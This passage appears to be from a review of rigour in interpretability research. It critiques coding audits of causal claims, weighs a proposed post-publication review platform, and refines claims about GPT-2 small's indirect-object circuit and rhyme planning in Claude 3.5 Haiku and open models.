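Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, with one person coding them. No paper had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Five papers used a validation metric as causal support without separating it from identification, and three did so in part. The other two separated validation from identification, and both were mainly about how such metrics fail.

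The coder searched the main texts, and anyone can check whether a section exists, so that finding is fairly secure. Some of Lin and Liu's descriptions of the papers are less reliable. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads for the indirect-object identification (IOI) task, but the published circuit has 26 heads. They also write that Bricken and colleagues (2023), in an early study of sparse autoencoders, attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, but that study used a small one-layer transformer.

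These mistakes don't change the counts, but another one might. Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test or sensitivity analysis for the IOI paper, and they say the paper never addresses the concern about parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test to detect missing routes, and they reported large violations of it. They didn't present this as a test of an identification assumption, but it serves much of the same purpose.

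The second audit covered 30 papers. Its two coders read only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year. Lin and Liu again report that no paper had a dedicated assumptions section, but an abstract has no room for one, so the result was almost guaranteed and is not evidence about the main texts.

Lin and Liu also report that both coders found a metric substituted for an assumption in 19 of the 30 papers. Only one coder found a substitution in another seven, so the total is 26 if one coder is enough.

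Agreement was worse on whether papers disclosed their assumptions. The coders agreed on 57% of papers, compared with roughly 40% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. When another coder checked the 30 papers, agreement with the earlier codes was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.08. Lin and Liu argue that low agreement strengthens their case, because it suggests that papers don't state assumptions recognisably. That may be true, but unclear coding rules or reading only abstracts would also produce low agreement.

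They accept that the exact counts depend on the coding rules, and they sensibly don't rest their case on them. Neither 19 nor 26 out of 30 is suitable to cite as the rate at which interpretability papers omit their assumptions. The argument that a metric can be high while an assumption is false doesn't depend on that rate.

### Reviewing after publication

A form that authors complete before publication can't record what other people discover later. Lan and colleagues begin with the dispute over group multiplication, in which a third paper reconciled the first two. They propose three things:

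- **Continuous reviewing.** Researchers would post replications, negative results and unfinished experiments on a shared platform. They could comment at any time on a single plot or choice of metric.
- **Shared guidelines.** Users would propose rules, argue about them using experiments on the platform, and revise them as methods change.
- **Source-tracked claims.** Each claim would link to the experiments, assumptions and other claims that support it. If one of those failed, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it.

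This would require more work from reviewers than from authors. People currently get little credit for checking someone else's plot, so Lan and colleagues suggest public profiles that list a person's reviews and replications.

The platform could preserve results such as one from a forum comment, in which a researcher re-examined the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing. The test recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, and the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone who reads only the IOI paper would not learn of this result.

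Another example is an imagined audit of a medical model that labels patients' descriptions as urgent or not. The auditors measure only how much each patch raises the probability of "urgent", which can mislead if the model has other possible outputs. Suppose "urgent", "not urgent" and "unclear" each have a probability of one-third, and a patch rules out "unclear". The probability of "urgent" rises to one-half, but the model still has no preference between "urgent" and "not urgent". An auditor who recalculated the results as logit differences would see that the difference between these two labels is still zero.

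Lan and colleagues also built a tool in which a language model checks an explanation of a circuit for ten kinds of evidence. A toy explanation of the IOI circuit passed eight checks but failed those for repeated runs from different starting points and for how the search handled ties. The check on ties is useful because Sheng and Fu found that random tie-breaking removed nearly all the overlap between two circuits. But the tool checks only whether the text offers evidence, so an explanation based on a badly designed experiment could still pass.

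The proposal to score claims automatically is less convincing. Researchers or AI agents would assign weights to the reasons for a claim, and the platform would calculate how certain the claim is. If two researchers disagree about a weight, they will also disagree about the score. Lan and colleagues say people should treat the scores only as suggestions.

### Objections to the rules

Some researchers see interpretability as engineering, which doesn't need causal claims. Lin and Liu reply that their rules cover only papers that use causal vocabulary, so a team that reports how many harmful requests its detector caught could ignore the rules. Lan and colleagues consider the related view that practical success is enough, and answer that someone still has to define success, because a steering method can do well on one benchmark and fail on cases the benchmark left out.

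Other researchers may object that the field is too young for formal rules. Lin and Liu say they are only asking authors to state the assumptions their experiments already rely on, not imposing a single theory of causation. Lan and colleagues would start with drafts that anyone can challenge, and they expect guidance on broad methods such as activation patching to outlast particular tools. The objection is stronger against the checklist's rung items, because even specialists haven't agreed where common verbs and methods belong. It is a weak reason not to ask authors which prompts they used or which alternatives they tested.

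Authors could also follow the rules by rote, pasting "we assume that patching does not activate parallel circuits" into every paper. Lin and Liu even supply templates, but they want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so they would treat the checklist as only one part of an evaluation. The requirement to explain how the conclusions would change is probably the hardest to satisfy with copied text, because the explanation has to refer to the paper's own results.

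### "GPT-2 small uses this circuit to identify indirect objects"

This sentence describes the original network, and the evidence for it comes from interventions on that network. The difficulties are with "identify indirect objects", "uses" and "this circuit".

In the standard test sentences, the indirect object is also the only name that appears once. The model could therefore choose it without any representation of grammar. Errors became much more common when Wang and colleagues repeated that name elsewhere, so repetition clearly matters. A safer description of the task gives:

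> GPT-2 small uses this circuit to choose the name that appears only once.

"Uses" is still too strong. The faithfulness test shows what the circuit's heads can do when the other heads no longer respond normally, but not that the intact model relies on them to the same extent:

> This circuit is enough, with the model's MLPs, to preserve most of GPT-2 small's preference for the name that appears only once.

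Alternatives to "this circuit" survive, including the smaller naïve circuit. The score also depends on the ablation and the prompts, so the supported version names both:

> In GPT-2 small, a set of 26 attention heads and all the MLPs preserve 87% of the model's average preference for the name that appears only once, when the other heads are held at their average outputs over sentences with three different names. The test used sentences from 15 templates. Other sets of heads may preserve as much.

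To justify "uses these heads", researchers could ablate random subsets of the other heads on new kinds of sentence and check that the error on each prompt stays small. Removing the 26 heads from the intact model should also destroy the preference, even when other heads can compensate. To justify "the circuit", researchers would also need to search for rival circuits.

The claim that a circuit identifies indirect objects needs testing on sentences in which grammar and repetition favour different names. In "Mary was thirsty and Mary had no money, so John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", but a circuit that picks the name that appears only once would answer "John". If the model answers correctly and the circuit doesn't, the circuit can't explain how the model handles indirect objects in general.

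### "The model plans its rhyme in advance"

Claude 3.5 Haiku follows "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues made an attribution graph to explain the word "rabbit". It contains features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. Because the graph describes a replacement model, which Ameisen and colleagues warn may use different mechanisms, the graph alone supports only this:

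> In the replacement model for this prompt, features for possible rhymes at the line break contribute to the choice of "rabbit".

Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which the model writes one word at a time and finds a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line. To plan, the model must represent the future word at an earlier position, and that representation must influence all the words leading up to the future word.

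Lindsey and colleagues also tested the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line could end with "a powerful habit", and the words before the ending changed to fit. They also suppressed both candidates and injected a "green" feature, trying this at different tokens. It affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. These experiments are good evidence that something at the line break influences how the model writes this line.

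In a wider test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time. This is weaker evidence about rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. The test therefore shows more about what an injected feature can do than about how the model normally finds rhymes. In one published example of a successful "rabbit" injection, the line ends with "hare", which suggests that the feature represents a meaning and not just a word.

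Even the carrot couplet has other possible explanations. The word "carrot" may lead the model to represent rabbits whether or not the line has to rhyme, though that wouldn't explain "habit". The model may also keep several candidates available at the line break and select one later, whereas "plans its rhyme" suggests that it has already selected one.

The evidence from other models is mixed. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) separates three claims: steering works at only one position, that position is the line break, and the planned word is active there. Jacopin tested four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Steering worked best at a single position, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, where the rhyme word was due. Random features also had their largest effects at the end, though these effects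 were much smaller. A peak in a steering graph can therefore reflect closeness to the output rather than where the model made a decision.

Jacopin then steered at the line break while the models wrote a whole line. The injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. He had found his features by searching for ones that promote particular words, so he could have missed features that represent a plan. To avoid this problem, he copied the entire activation at the line break, at every layer, from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. In his view, the results limit how far the original finding extends but do not refute it.

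Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested larger models and found a clear difference between the information present in a model and the information it uses. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models they tested. But patching the line break had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

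In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, the influence moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30, and patching there changed up to 63% of lines to the other rhyme. The 95% interval is wide (48–78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, but five heads together accounted for most of the transfer. The result concerns the rhyming sound, so Gemma may encode the "-ight" sound at the line break without having selected a specific word such as "night".

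A model could also plan from somewhere other than the line break. *What's the plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) reports that steering can alter both the planned ending and the words leading to it across 23 open models. According to Ma and Rui, that study found that most of the models kept the relevant information at the last word of the first line. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) steered rhyme features in Qwen3 models and compared the new lines with ordinary random variation. Steering changed the intermediate words more than random sampling did in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

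"The model" therefore has to become a named model, and "plans its rhyme" has to become what the experiments measured:

> When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes this couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changes the last word of the next line and the words leading up to it.

An author could then add that such features appeared in about half of the poems examined.

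A stronger claim would need an experiment on a large random sample of couplets, including those where nobody has found planned-word features. Researchers would write pairs of first lines that differ in rhyme but are otherwise as similar as possible. They would copy the whole activation at the line break from one to the other at its normal strength, without freezing the attention patterns, and let Claude write the whole second line. As a control, they would copy the activation from another line with the same rhyme. If the ending and the words before it usually followed the copied activation, an author could write that Claude 3.5 Haiku usually prepares its rhyme before starting the line.

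To claim that the model has chosen the word and not just the sound, researchers would also need pairs of prompts that share a rhyme but lead to different words, such as "rabbit" and "habit". Copying the activation should then change one word to the other.
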